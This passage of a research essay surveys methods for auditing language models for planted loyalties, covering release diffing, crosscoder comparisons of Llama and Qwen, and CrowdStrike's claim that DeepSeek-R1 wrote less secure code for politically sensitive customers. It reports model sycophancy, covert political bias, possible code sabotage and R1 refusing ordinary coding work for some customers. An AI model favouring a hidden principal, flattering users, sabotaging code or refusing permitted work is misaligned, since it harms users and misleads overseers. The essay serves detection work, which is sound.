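The first obstacle with closed models is getting their logits. A complete set of probabilities would work just as well, because the logarithm of a token's probability equals its logit minus a number that is the same for every token at that position. The same tokens therefore show the largest gains. The most likely tokens alone are a poor substitute, because a token can gain a great deal and still rank far below them, as "chocolate" could in a passage about football. Kempf and colleagues tried a related method on the two Gemini releases, using the 20 most likely tokens at each position.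 They looked for places where the models disagreed sharply and had both continue the text from there. Most of the differences concerned formatting, such as whether equations had single or double dollar signs around them.

An update within one generation, like the one to GPT-4o, probably keeps the tokenizer and the pretraining, but the newer release may not be trained from the older one. OpenAI says that each GPT-4o update involved new post-training, and describes post-training as a process that starts from a pretrained base. If every update goes back to that base, the newer release doesn't inherit the older one's post-training, and a word can have a high Δ merely because the older model's training had made that word less likely.

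A new generation may also change the tokenizer and the pretraining. If the tokenizer changes, the auditor can compute Δ throughout only after aligning the two models' tokens, as researchers have done for Llama and Qwen. Aligning tokens can't correct for new pretraining, because a word can gain simply by being more common in the newer data. A company that was in the news between the two training runs would rise in the ranking even if nobody had tried to favour it. Methods that compare only the models' answers still work across generations, but they also pick up the effects of the new data.

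### Innocent differences

Most changes between releases have nothing to do with a loyalty. When Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining to a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the step-by-step reasoning of its R1 model, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps" and "Okay", which reflect a new product feature. They also describe a way to group tokens that tend to rise together. For a model with false beliefs about both cakes and Python comments, the method put cake words in one group and programming words in another, though "Cake" also appeared among the programming words. Grouping might help an auditor set aside the effects of ordinary changes, but this model had only two planted topics, and a commercial update changes far more.

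The diffing agent's findings on real Gemini releases were equally mundane. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused requests about weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only when the user mentioned self-harm. Gemini 3 Flash was better than its predecessor at writing text of an exact length, and it tended to name the heroes of short stories "Elias Thorne". If that had been the name of a real executive, an auditor could easily have mistaken this for an implanted loyalty.

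An auditor can reduce this error by testing both releases on matched controls, such as similar companies. If the newer model is warmer towards the suspected principal and equally warmer towards the controls, a general change of tone explains the result. If it is warmer only towards the suspected principal, the auditor still has to consider whether recent news about the principal entered the training data.

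### Loyalties that cancel out

The opposite error is to clear a model because it matches its predecessor. Let b be the amount by which a release favours the suspected principal over a matched control. The comparison measures b(new) − b(old), which is zero if both releases have the same loyalty, however strong.

The GPT-4o case may include a mild version of this. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates". If the previous version was already somewhat sycophantic, using it as the reference would understate the problem. Longer-running effects may not have shown up at all. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and found that posts about emotional attachment to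 the chatbot, and about using it for mental health support, began to rise almost as soon as GPT-4o launched in May 2024. The paper's monitoring method could have detected the increase by October 2024, six months before the update that OpenAI withdrew. Forum posts show what users chose to write about and don't prove that the model caused the trend. But if the original GPT-4o encouraged attachment, comparing one later version with the next would not have revealed it.

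Traits can also pass from one release to the next through training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one model's fondness for goblin and gremlin metaphors across later releases. After GPT-5.1 launched, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, which didn't look alarming at the time. The habit grew with later releases, and OpenAI eventually found that a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality had favoured answers that mentioned such creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". During training, though, mentions rose at almost the same relative rate without the Nerdy instructions.

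OpenAI thinks reusing model outputs as training examples reinforced the habit, and it found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model had begun training before anyone identified the cause, and it used the words even more than GPT-5.4. Favourable remarks about a company could spread in the same way. Someone would need to plant them only once, and later releases would then have the same bias as the earlier models auditors compare them with.

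A loyalty that grows slowly is hard to see between neighbouring releases. Suppose a model favours a principal in about half of its answers to a set of questions, and each of four updates adds three percentage points. To detect one step at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs roughly 2,100 answers from each release. Detecting the twelve-point gap between the latest release and the one before all four updates takes only about 130 from each. Older references are therefore worth having, even though they introduce more differences unrelated to loyalty.

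### Keeping a reference

Old releases of closed models do not stay available indefinitely. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, though developers could still use it through the API. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI would shut down the API's separate chatgpt-4o-latest model three days later. According to OpenAI's documentation, a model no longer accepts requests through the standard API once it reaches its shutdown date.

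A model may change while keeping the same name. In October 2026 OpenAI updated "chat-latest", which always points to the newest ChatGPT model. An auditor who used that name in September and again in November would have tested two different models. Names that include a date should be safer, but *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a possible exception. The same test was run on gpt-4o-2024-08-06 eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June. One measure averaged 1.176 in May and was exactly zero in every June run. After verifying the protocol and the model name, the researchers concluded that OpenAI must have updated the model silently. This is a single case, however, and an undetected fault in the test could also have produced the eight zeros.

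Auditors can preserve a reference by collecting each model's answers when it comes out and storing them with the date and exact model name. They can't ask a model new questions after it is shut down, so the prompts should cover every plausible principal from the start, with a matched control for each.

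## Llama against Qwen: comparing independently trained open models

An auditor can't rely on an earlier release for comparison if the suspect model is its developer's first, or if the auditor suspects every model the developer has made. The auditor can instead compare the model with one from another company. Jiralerspong and Bricken did this with four open models in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, comparing the models' activations as well as their answers.

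The study compared two pairs of models. The first was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The second was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which the Chinese company DeepSeek built on Alibaba's Qwen3 8B base model. The two models in each pair have no known common ancestor. There is no evidence that anyone planted a loyalty in any of the four, so the study shows what kinds of difference appear between ordinary models from different companies.

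### One dictionary for two models

An auditor can't subtract Llama's activations from Qwen's, because the 57th activation in one model doesn't correspond to the 57th in the other. The two models may also have different numbers of activations per token. At the layers Jiralerspong and Bricken used, the DeepSeek model has 4,096 per token and GPT-OSS has 2,880.

A crosscoder gets around this by describing both models with one dictionary of features. For each token, it

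1. multiplies each model's activations by an encoder, a matrix specific to that model, which gives every feature in the dictionary a score;
2. averages the two models' scores for each feature;
3. keeps only the highest scores, about 200 per token in this study, and sets the rest to zero;
4. multiplies the remaining scores by a decoder, another matrix specific to each model, to rebuild that model's activations.

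Training adjusts the matrices until the rebuilt activations are close to the originals. The dictionary had 131,072 features, but only about 200 of them can describe any one token, so each tends to represent something recognisable, such as Hong Kong's political status.

Each feature i has a decoder vector in model A and another in model B. The longer the vector, the more the feature contributes to that model's activations. Researchers compare the two lengths with the relative decoder norm:

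R_i^A = ‖d_i^A‖ / (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖)

A feature whose vector has length 3 in Llama and length 1 in Qwen gets a score of 0.75 for Llama. Scores near 0.5 indicate a feature that both models share, scores near 1 indicate one that only Llama has, and scores near 0 indicate one that only Qwen has.

Crosscoders find fewer features exclusive to one model than they should. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues attribute this to training, which rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes each active feature. If a feature brings a gain g in one model with a penalty c, then a feature shared by both models is worth 2(g − c) and an exclusive one only g − c. When the dictionary is too small to hold everything the models represent, shared features therefore take priority. An exclusive feature is learned only if it covers several unrelated things, which makes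 it hard to interpret. In comparisons of Anthropic's models, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested the explanation on artificial data. With 4,096 places for 450 true features, exclusive and shared features were active equally often. With 1,024 places for 700 true features, exclusive features were again more active. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoders cap the number of active features at about 200 instead of penalizing them, but features still compete to be active.

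### Reserving places for differences

To counter this bias, Jiralerspong and Bricken introduced the dedicated feature crosscoder, which divides the dictionary before training starts. In their main experiments, 5% of the features could describe only model A, 5% only model B, and the other 90% both. If I_A, I_B and I_S are these three sets, training minimises

L = ‖x^A − x̂^A(I_A ∪ I_S)‖² + ‖x^B − x̂^B(I_B ∪ I_S)‖² + αL_aux

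Here x^A is model A's real activation and x̂^A(I_A ∪ I_S) is its reconstruction from A's own features and the shared ones. The last term revives features that have stopped activating. A feature in I_A plays no part in reconstructing model B's activation, so training doesn't push it to become shared, and its relative decoder norm is exactly 1. In the standard crosscoder, even the 500 most Llama-specific features averaged only 0.888.

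The size of each model's exclusive set is fixed in advance at 5%, or about 6,553 features, and training pushes toward filling it however many real differences there are. This is a drawback for auditors, because a feature's presence in the set partly reflects the choice of size.

### Matching the tokens

A crosscoder needs activations from the same point in the same text, and models with different tokenizers divide text differently. One might read "1989" as a single token and another as "198" and "9". (Tokenizers also affect the probabilities that models give to text, but this method doesn't use those.)

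Jiralerspong and Bricken's alignment algorithm steps through both token sequences and pairs the next two tokens if they contain the same text. Otherwise, it adds tokens to whichever side has less text until the two sides match. For example, if one side has "1989" and the other has "198", it adds "9" to the second. It then keeps only the activation at the last token on each side, in this case "1989" and "9". The researchers hope that attention makes this activation reflect the whole stretch of text.

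When the algorithm can't find a match, it skips the rest of the text. In a trial on 1,000 texts, it fully aligned 992 for Llama and Qwen and 991 for GPT-OSS and the DeepSeek model. Of the 17 failures, 14 were chats and 14 contained special characters, such as curly quotation marks or emoji.

The researchers trained each crosscoder on 100 million aligned pairs of activations from the models' middle layers. Half came from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. They excluded activations with norms more than twice the typical value, because Qwen produced some with norms ten times that value, especially at the first token. Collecting the activations took about a day on three Nvidia H100s, and training took another day on one. An outside auditor could afford this for any two models with public weights.

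As with Diff Mining, the choice of text limits what the method can find. FineWeb is in English, so the dictionary might have no feature for a loyalty that operates only in Chinese.

### Checking the dictionary

No one has a list of the true differences between Llama and Qwen, so Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the method on artificial data where they knew the differences. They created 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space, and gave each of two simulated models about 51 that the other lacked. To imitate a difference in architecture, they applied a random linear transformation to all of one model's concepts and shifted them slightly. The dedicated crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the standard one, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. It usually also raised more false alarms, mostly by listing shared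 concepts as exclusive. The researchers accept this because an auditor can discard a false alarm after further tests, but can't investigate a feature that the crosscoder missed.

In this artificial world, one transformation always turns A's version of a shared concept into B's. Real models may not correspond so neatly. To find out how well Llama and Qwen do, the researchers took three directions that another method had found in Llama, which make it sycophantic, "evil" or prone to invent facts. None closely matched any single feature in the dictionary (the highest cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.38). They translated each direction v^A by finding the ten shared features most similar to it in Llama and averaging those features' decoder vectors in Qwen:

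v^B = Σ w_i d_i^B / Σ w_i

The weight w_i is the cosine similarity between v^A and feature i's decoder vector in Llama. The researchers then rescaled v^B to the length of v^A. Steering Qwen with the translated directions had much the same effects as steering Llama with the originals. Both models flattered excessively, and both invented Nobel Prize winners. The match was looser for the "evil" direction, which made Llama nihilistic and Qwen manipulative. The results support the shared part of the dictionary but don't test whether the exclusive features really are exclusive.

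For that, the researchers needed a way of translating features that didn't depend on the crosscoder. They trained a separate linear map to predict one model's activations from the other's. The map turns a feature's decoder vector d in Llama into its nearest equivalent in Qwen, d′ = Wd + b. They steered Llama with d and Qwen with d′ while asking open questions such as "What's on your mind?" Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and

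exclusivity score = 6 − similarity

A feature for legal language made both models fixate on the word "problem", so it scored 1. A feature for floating islands scored 5 because it made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort, while its translation made Qwen repeat "the user is the user".

Qwen's training text must have mentioned floating islands too. The high score shows that the linear map failed to transfer Llama's feature to Qwen. Qwen may have no such feature, it may spread the concept over several features, or the map may be inaccurate. The score is still useful for comparing the two crosscoders. Among features with a clear steering effect, those from the dedicated crosscoder's exclusive sets mostly scored 5, while many of the standard crosscoder's most exclusive features scored 1.

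The dedicated crosscoder reconstructed the models' activations as well as the other kind did. Both accounted for 81.7% of the variation, so either would miss a difference in the remaining 18%.

### What the comparisons found

The researchers labelled each feature by showing Claude the texts that activated it most strongly. They then steered the models with the features whose labels suggested worrying behaviour. A steering strength of 1 adds a feature at the highest level it reached in the training text.

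One of Qwen's exclusive features, which Jiralerspong and Bricken call Chinese Communist Party (CCP) alignment, was active on text about human rights, dissent and persecution in China. Asked about 4 June 1989, the unsteered Qwen declined to answer. With the feature suppressed, it described the protests, the use of the military and reports of civilian casualties. With the feature amplified, it defended the government's actions as a way to maintain stability. Jiralerspong and Bricken also steered both models on 30 questions about China and had Claude rate the answers. Steering moved Qwen's answers towards or away from the party's positions without making them incoherent, but had almost no effect on Llama's.

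Three narrower features concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese loans to developing countries. Amplifying them made Qwen bring up politics unprompted. When asked what was on its mind with the Taiwan feature amplified, Qwen wrote that it represented the Chinese government. The researchers also tested whether the broad feature was related to propaganda in general, but when they used it to steer Qwen on controversial questions about other countries, Qwen still started talking about the Communist Party.

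Researchers found a feature in Llama that they call American exceptionalism. When asked which nation was the pinnacle of human achievement, the unsteered model suggested Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada. When they steered the model with the feature at a strength of 0.5, it ranked the United States first in many fields. At a strength of 5, it praised America when asked to describe Italy.

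The evidence is stronger for the CCP feature in Qwen than for the American feature in Llama. Suppressing the CCP feature changed Qwen's answers, so the feature contributes to how Qwen normally behaves. Suppressing the American feature had no notable effect on Llama. Steering can make Llama boast about America, but this doesn't show that it normally tends to. An auditor looking for a loyalty needs evidence like Qwen's, because a disposition that appears only under steering may never affect a user.

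The second pair of models produced three more features:

| Model | Feature | Amplified | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Copyright refusal | Refuses to give a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds | Attempts song lyrics and book passages, mostly inventing them |
| GPT-OSS-20B | ChatGPT identity | Calls itself ChatGPT, reliably only once the text becomes incoherent | No clear effect reported |
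| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | CCP alignment | Gives propaganda-like answers | Answers questions that it otherwise censors |

All three had the top exclusivity score, as did the political features in Llama and Qwen. Steering with the ChatGPT feature made GPT-OSS mention ChatGPT without making it favour OpenAI. An auditor could still mistake this feature for a loyalty, because it is exclusive to one model and concerns that model's maker. A model needs some representation of its maker to answer questions about who built it. Claude's label was also misleading, since it described the feature as references to OpenAI as a non-profit research organisation. Only steering revealed the connection with the model's own identity.

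DeepSeek started from Qwen3 8B's base model, so the feature may have come from Alibaba's pretraining in both cases. This makes the DeepSeek result weaker than a replication in a separate model of Chinese origin, which is how the researchers present it. The result still shows that the method can find a similar feature against a different reference model.

### Stability across training runs

Crosscoder training is partly random, so Jiralerspong and Bricken repeated the Llama–Qwen comparison with different random seeds, which set a run's starting values. They also tried smaller exclusive sets. The table gives their results for the five features they emphasise.

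| Feature | Standard crosscoder | 1% exclusive | 3% exclusive | 5%, seed 1 | 5%, seed 2 | 5%, seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment (Qwen) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese lending (Qwen) | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Taiwan (Qwen) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hong Kong (Qwen) | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

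The broad CCP feature appeared every time. The standard crosscoder also found it but ranked 1,897 features as more exclusive to Qwen, so an auditor who read only the top of the list would have missed it.

Some of these matches are loose. In the first 5% run, Claude's label for the CCP feature mentions only China. The second run has only a label for authoritarian regimes in general, with an emphasis on communist governments. In the third, the two most similar labels are for topics sensitive in China and for authoritarian regimes in general, including Cuba and Ethiopia. Counting all of these as one feature is reasonable, but it takes judgement.

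Narrow features appeared with some random seeds and not others. A loyalty to one person is a narrower subject than the politics of China, so a single crosscoder could easily miss it. An auditor who trains only one and finds nothing about a suspect has little evidence that the model isn't loyal to that person.

### What else was exclusive

Most of the exclusive features had no apparent connection with any difference in behaviour. In the first 5% run, 5,129 of Qwen's exclusive features and 4,133 of Llama's were active and had reliable labels. That was too many to read, so the researchers had Claude flag those that might matter. It flagged 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama, nearly all concerning general safety topics. The largest group was violence for Qwen (60 features) and sexual content for Llama (141).

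Many of the flagged features had a counterpart on the other model's list. Both lists included features for hacking, medical misinformation and attempts to bypass safety rules, yet both models refused such requests in similar ways. The researchers suggest that either the models produce this behavior through different internal mechanisms or the crosscoder failed to match equivalent features. They found no such duplicates for the political features, as only Llama's list included American exceptionalism and only Qwen's included alignment with the Chinese government.

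The top exclusivity score of 5 doesn't separate the important features from the rest. A random sample of features with that score included hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and leap years, dowries and the Django web framework in Qwen. A top score therefore doesn't by itself show that a developer implanted a feature. The political features stand out because of how steering them changes the model's output, and the score adds little to that evidence.

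The term "exclusive" has a limited meaning here. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that Llama does not lack the concept of CCP alignment. They claim only that Qwen has a distinct direction for it with no direct linear equivalent in Llama. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether exclusive features reflect a real difference in how two models process information or only a more superficial difference in how they represent it.

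*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), which compares a mixture of experts with a dense model, suggests that architecture alone can affect which features look exclusive. When researchers compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, the relative decoder norms usually form three separate groups, one for each model and one for shared features. In this study, the norms formed no such clear groups, and the dense model had many more exclusive features than the mixture of experts. GPT-OSS-20B is also a mixture of experts, and the DeepSeek model is dense.

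### Finding what one already suspects

The researchers say they expected to find the ideological features because earlier work had shown that a DeepSeek model refused to discuss topics sensitive to the Chinese government. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a plain-language account by the same two researchers, adds that they picked the four models as good candidates for revealing notable differences. Although the crosscoder was not instructed to look for politics, the researchers had politics in mind when they chose from thousands of its features. Copyright refusal is better evidence that the method can find unexpected differences, because the researchers hadn't known about that one beforehand.

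An auditor testing for a loyalty would also start with suspects, but would have to change the instructions Claude was given for flagging features. Those instructions listed discrimination, censorship, deception, violence and similar harms, along with anything else concerning, but didn't mention favouring a person or company. Claude could easily have dismissed a feature labelled "references to a car company's chief executive" as harmless. An auditor could instead search the labels for each name on a list of suspected principals and steer the model with every match, even those that seem unimportant.

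A match would still leave its cause unknown. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where their features came from. Anthropic says that developers could have chosen the behaviours deliberately, or that the behaviours could have emerged unintentionally from the training data. For Qwen, possible causes include Chinese rules on what AI models may say. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also separates shared from private features. It attributes the private ones to architecture, training objectives or learned parameters, which together cover nearly everything that can differ between two models.

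Methods that get closer to identifying the cause of a difference between models need more access. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal of research on model internals, describes one called stage-wise diffing. It separates the effects of new training data from the effects of changes to the model, but requires two checkpoints of the same model and the data used to train them. An auditor with all of that wouldn't need Llama as a reference.

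### Neither model is neutral

Qwen looks partisan towards the Chinese government when Llama is the reference, and Llama looks partisan towards the United States when the reference is Qwen. The crosscoder treats both models alike, so its output doesn't show that one is normal and the other biased.

As with successive releases, the comparison measures only a difference in bias. If Qwen's answers are friendlier to China than Llama's, Qwen may favour China, Llama may disfavour it, or both. Neither model was trained from the other, so the difference doesn't show what any stage of training changed.

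Auditors can judge some responses by a standard outside the models. Historians and journalists have documented the killings in Beijing in June 1989, so Qwen's refusal to discuss them is a departure from the record regardless of how Llama responds. No comparable record settles whether the United States is the greatest country in the world, or whether a model praises a company more than the company deserves.

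Adding reference models would help a little. *SharedSAE* (2026) fits one dictionary to four different base models of about a billion weights each, and can attach further models without changing the shared features. With several references, an auditor could see whether the suspect model differs from all of them or only from one. But if most of the references come from American companies or were trained on similar English web pages, an assumption they share will look neutral even if it isn't.

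The choice of reference model also determines which loyalties an auditor can detect. If the researchers had compared Qwen3-8B with the DeepSeek model, CCP alignment would probably have been among the shared features, and neither model would have stood out. An auditor who suspects loyalty to a government needs a reference model that the government could not have influenced. For suspected loyalty to a company or a person, a model from another developer in the same country may suffice if the suspected principal had no access to that model's training.

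The method needs both models' weights, so two rival companies could use it to check each other's closed models only if they shared their weights or gave them to a third party they both trusted. Anthropic says the method has not yet been applied to frontier models.

### A test with no difference to find

A method that always produces a list of differences should be tried on two models that have none. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, did this for a different type of crosscoder, which compares a model with a fine-tuned version of itself. If Δ is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's, they add this term to the quantity that training minimises:

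L_Δ = ‖Δ − (W_ft − W_base) z_Δ‖²

W_ft and W_base are the two decoders, and z_Δ contains the scores of the features not reserved as shared. The term makes the crosscoder concentrate on whatever fine-tuning changed, even if the change is small. In trials on ten model organisms, it found features that caused the planted behaviour in all ten, compared with six for the best older crosscoder tested.

Kassem and colleagues then compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the crosscoder correctly found no difference between them. The features that were free to differ had relative decoder norms between 0.492 and 0.506, very close to the 0.5 of a shared feature, and steering with them produced no consistent behaviour. However, real changes may also produce values close to 0.5. In a trial on altered models, the most extreme value was 52.5, presumably 0.525 written as a percentage.

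This null test gives the auditor a baseline, since a feature well outside the range found for identical models is unlikely to be an accident of the method. No similar baseline exists for Llama and Qwen. The auditor would need two models that differed in architecture, tokenizer and training data but not in any way that mattered, and no one knows how to make such a pair. Comparing Llama with itself wouldn't help, because it would leave out the differences that cause most of the false alarms. A dedicated feature crosscoder couldn't pass the test in the same form anyway, because its exclusive features have norms of exactly 1 or 0 by construction, even if the two models are identical.

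Researchers could run a partial check by training two models on the same data from different random starting weights. Any feature that appeared exclusive to one model couldn't be due to a difference in data or to an implant. Olmo 3's published data would let an outside group do this, though training at full size would be expensive.

The two types of crosscoder can't easily replace each other. Delta-Crosscoder requires both models to have the same architecture. Jiralerspong and Bricken found that their dedicated crosscoder can struggle with base and fine-tuned models, for reasons they don't yet understand. Kassem and colleagues describe the dedicated crosscoder as suited to large, stable differences and say that existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough for the small changes that narrow fine-tuning makes. A planted preference for one executive would probably be such a small change. An auditor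 comparing models from different developers could find it much harder to detect than Qwen's politics. The four-model study can't show how much harder, because it included no planted behaviour.

Without a null test, an auditor can get a rough baseline from the same comparison by using matched controls. Suppose the suspect model has an exclusive feature for one car company, and steering with it produces praise for that company. The auditor can look for exclusive features for other car companies and steer with those too. If several of them also produce praise, the first feature is probably an ordinary product of how the model represents companies.

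## DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words: one anomaly, several explanations

Auditors can sometimes test a suspect model without a second model by changing only the prompt. The American security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that the open model DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned Tibet or certain other subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Sabotage on behalf of the Chinese state could produce this result, but so could a side effect of censorship, a gap in the training data or an unreliable grader.

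### The CrowdStrike test

CrowdStrike compiled 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", and the researchers added a setting, a geopolitical phrase, both or neither. One version ended "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They ran every task five times in each of 121 configurations, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

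The researchers ran the full 671-billion-parameter R1 from its published weights, so that no filter in DeepSeek's app or API could affect the answers. Another language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human graded 85 of the answers by the same criteria, and the grading model's accuracy at identifying vulnerable code was 91%.

Some figures had already appeared in the Washington Post in September 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* repeats them. Together the two sets give these rates for R1:

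| Customer named in the prompt | Vulnerable code | Published |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | November |
| An industrial control system | 22.8% | September |
| An industrial control system based in Tibet | 27.2% | November |
| An industrial control system for the Islamic State | 42.1% | September |

R1 also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. Before refusing, R1 would write a detailed plan in its reasoning, often with snippets of code, and then answer with a one-line apology. CrowdStrike had added no filter, so it concludes that the refusals come from the weights.

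In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 for a complete web app for a Uyghur community. It built one with a working sign-up form but no access control, so anyone could open the administrator's page. Each time they repeated the request, the app had severe flaws. The same request for a football fan club also produced flaws, which CrowdStrike describes as much milder, though it gives no counts.

For comparison, CrowdStrike discusses two open models from Western companies, with 70 billion and 120 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-R1-distill-llama-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. It published no vulnerability rates for the Western models with the political phrases added. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in findings about insecure code. This doesn't make its published rates wrong, but it is a reason to want the missing ones.

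### How strong the Tibet result is

The rise from 19% to 27.2% is 8.2 percentage points, or a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%". One configuration yields 50 × 5 = 250 answers. Since 27.2% of 250 is exactly 68 and 22.8% is exactly 57, each of those percentages probably comes from a single configuration.

If the 19% also rests on 250 answers, and all the answers are independent, a z-test gives a p-value of about 0.03. But that comparison adds both the industrial control system and Tibet to the prompt. To isolate the effect of Tibet, we can compare the two industrial prompts. The one that mentions Tibet produced 68 vulnerable answers and the other produced 57, a difference of 4.4 points with a p-value of about 0.26. Nearly half of the published rise came with the words "industrial control system", which have nothing to do with Chinese politics.

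The answers aren't independent, either. Five attempts at one task tend to share the same flaw, so an auditor learns less from them than from attempts at five different tasks. Because every configuration used the same 50 tasks, comparing configurations task by task would account for this dependence, but outsiders would need the individual scores to do so.

Testing 121 configurations at the 5% level would also produce about six false alarms even if no phrase had any effect, and about three of them would point towards less secure code. A p-value of 0.03 wouldn't be significant after correcting for that many tests. In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) suspects that the company picked its worst case, and points out that readers don't learn the rate for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other settings.

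CrowdStrike probably has much better evidence than it published. Its lists contain 11 generic settings, 13 named organisations and 8 geopolitical phrases. If it combined every generic setting (or none) with every geopolitical phrase (or none), and used the named organisations alone, it tested 12 × 9 + 13 = 121 configurations. Tibet would then appear in 12 of them, or 3,000 answers. The company says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong lead to significantly less secure code. An 8-point rise across 3,000 answers would be very hard to explain by chance, but CrowdStrike hasn't released the pooled rates.

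Refusals complicate even the pooled comparison. If R1 refuses nearly half the requests to write code for Falun Gong, the tasks it completes may be harder or easier than those in the baseline.

### How much any phrase changes the code

Harmless changes to a prompt can also affect the security of the generated code. *The Language of Security* (2026) removed one grammatical part at a time from coding prompts and found that some removals significantly changed how often open models wrote insecure code. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) gave GPT-OSS-120B, an American model, prompts from different kinds of users and ran a security scanner on the resulting code. The scanner flagged 48 issues for the neutral user and between 34 and 71 for the others. The highest count is 48% above neutral, a larger relative rise than for Tibet, yet the study found no systematic pattern. Nearly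 all of the flagged issues were minor, so this rise isn't strictly comparable to the one for Tibet.

Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Identity or Prompt Noise?*, offer a way to tell such noise from a real effect. They had seven models write 30.7 million programs under irrelevant personas, including 112 nationalities. For each task, they shuffled the results among the personas 1,000 times and compared the real spread between personas with the shuffled spread. Before this comparison, country seemed to matter most in 12 of 14 model-benchmark combinations, but its median ratio of real to shuffled spread was 1.00, which is what chance alone would give. They tested no Chinese models and didn't measure security, but the same shuffle would work on CrowdStrike's scores.

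### Errors by the judge

A judge that is right 91% of the time can still measure a difference well if it makes the same errors in every configuration. Suppose a share v of the code is truly vulnerable, and the judge flags a share s of the vulnerable code and a share f of the secure code. The measured rate is then

m = s·v + f·(1 − v)

With s = 0.91 and f = 0.09, a measured rate of 19% implies that about 12% of the code is truly vulnerable. If the word "Tibet" makes the judge stricter, so that f rises to about 0.18, the measured rate becomes 27.2% without any change in the code.

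Judges' verdicts can shift by that much. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) reports that one judge, Llama 4, wrongly flagged 90.8% of safe C and C++ code under neutral wording and 56.6% under one kind of positive framing. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether its judge was given the system prompt. Even without the prompt, the judge might have been influenced by the code itself, since a program written for a Uyghur organisation may contain the organisation's name. The human checked 85 answers from a random sample, and too few of them can have mentioned Tibet to show whether the judge treated those answers differently.

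### A failed replication

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* describes four approaches Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh used to try to reproduce the result. In each security test, they compared two of CrowdStrike's prominent triggers with a control.

1. They gave R1 20 tasks, five times each, and had a language model grade the code from 1 to 5.
2. They replaced the grades with a yes-or-no question suited to each task, such as whether the code was open to SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into a database query.
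3. They tested whether the triggers made R1 worse at programming in general, using problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and others modelled on real software repairs.
4. They ran 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a set of security tests that Meta and CrowdStrike built together, and graded the code by static analysis, in which a program scans code for known flaws without running it.

None of the security tests showed a noticeable difference between the triggers and the control. R1 also solved the general programming problems normally, even for a fictional company devoted to promoting Falun Gong. In the repair problems, it started refusing only when the prompt added that the company was affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

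A reader objected to the first approach's baseline vulnerability rate of 85% and suspected that the tasks were too hard or the grader too strict. Kroiz replied that the grader had counted every score of 3 or above as vulnerable, and accepted that the grader's instructions might be at fault. After reading R1's baseline answers, the reader withdrew the objection and concluded that the code really was that insecure. Even so, such a high baseline leaves little room for a trigger to raise the rate. The gap between this baseline and CrowdStrike's 19% for the same model is eight times the size of the Tibet effect, so the choice of tasks and grading rules evidently affects the rate far more than the trigger does.

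The static analysis is the best of the four tests because the customer's name can't bias a scanner, but it tends to miss flaws of omission, such as the absent access control in the Uyghur app. All the tests were small. If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, an experiment with 100 answers per condition would find a significant difference only about 28% of the time, and one with 282 would find it about 64% of the time. Reaching 80% would take about 410 answers per condition. The failure to reproduce CrowdStrike's result is therefore only modest evidence against it. Kroiz and Singh say their approach may be to blame, since neither has a security background and CrowdStrike left out many details of its design.

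### Later tests on other models

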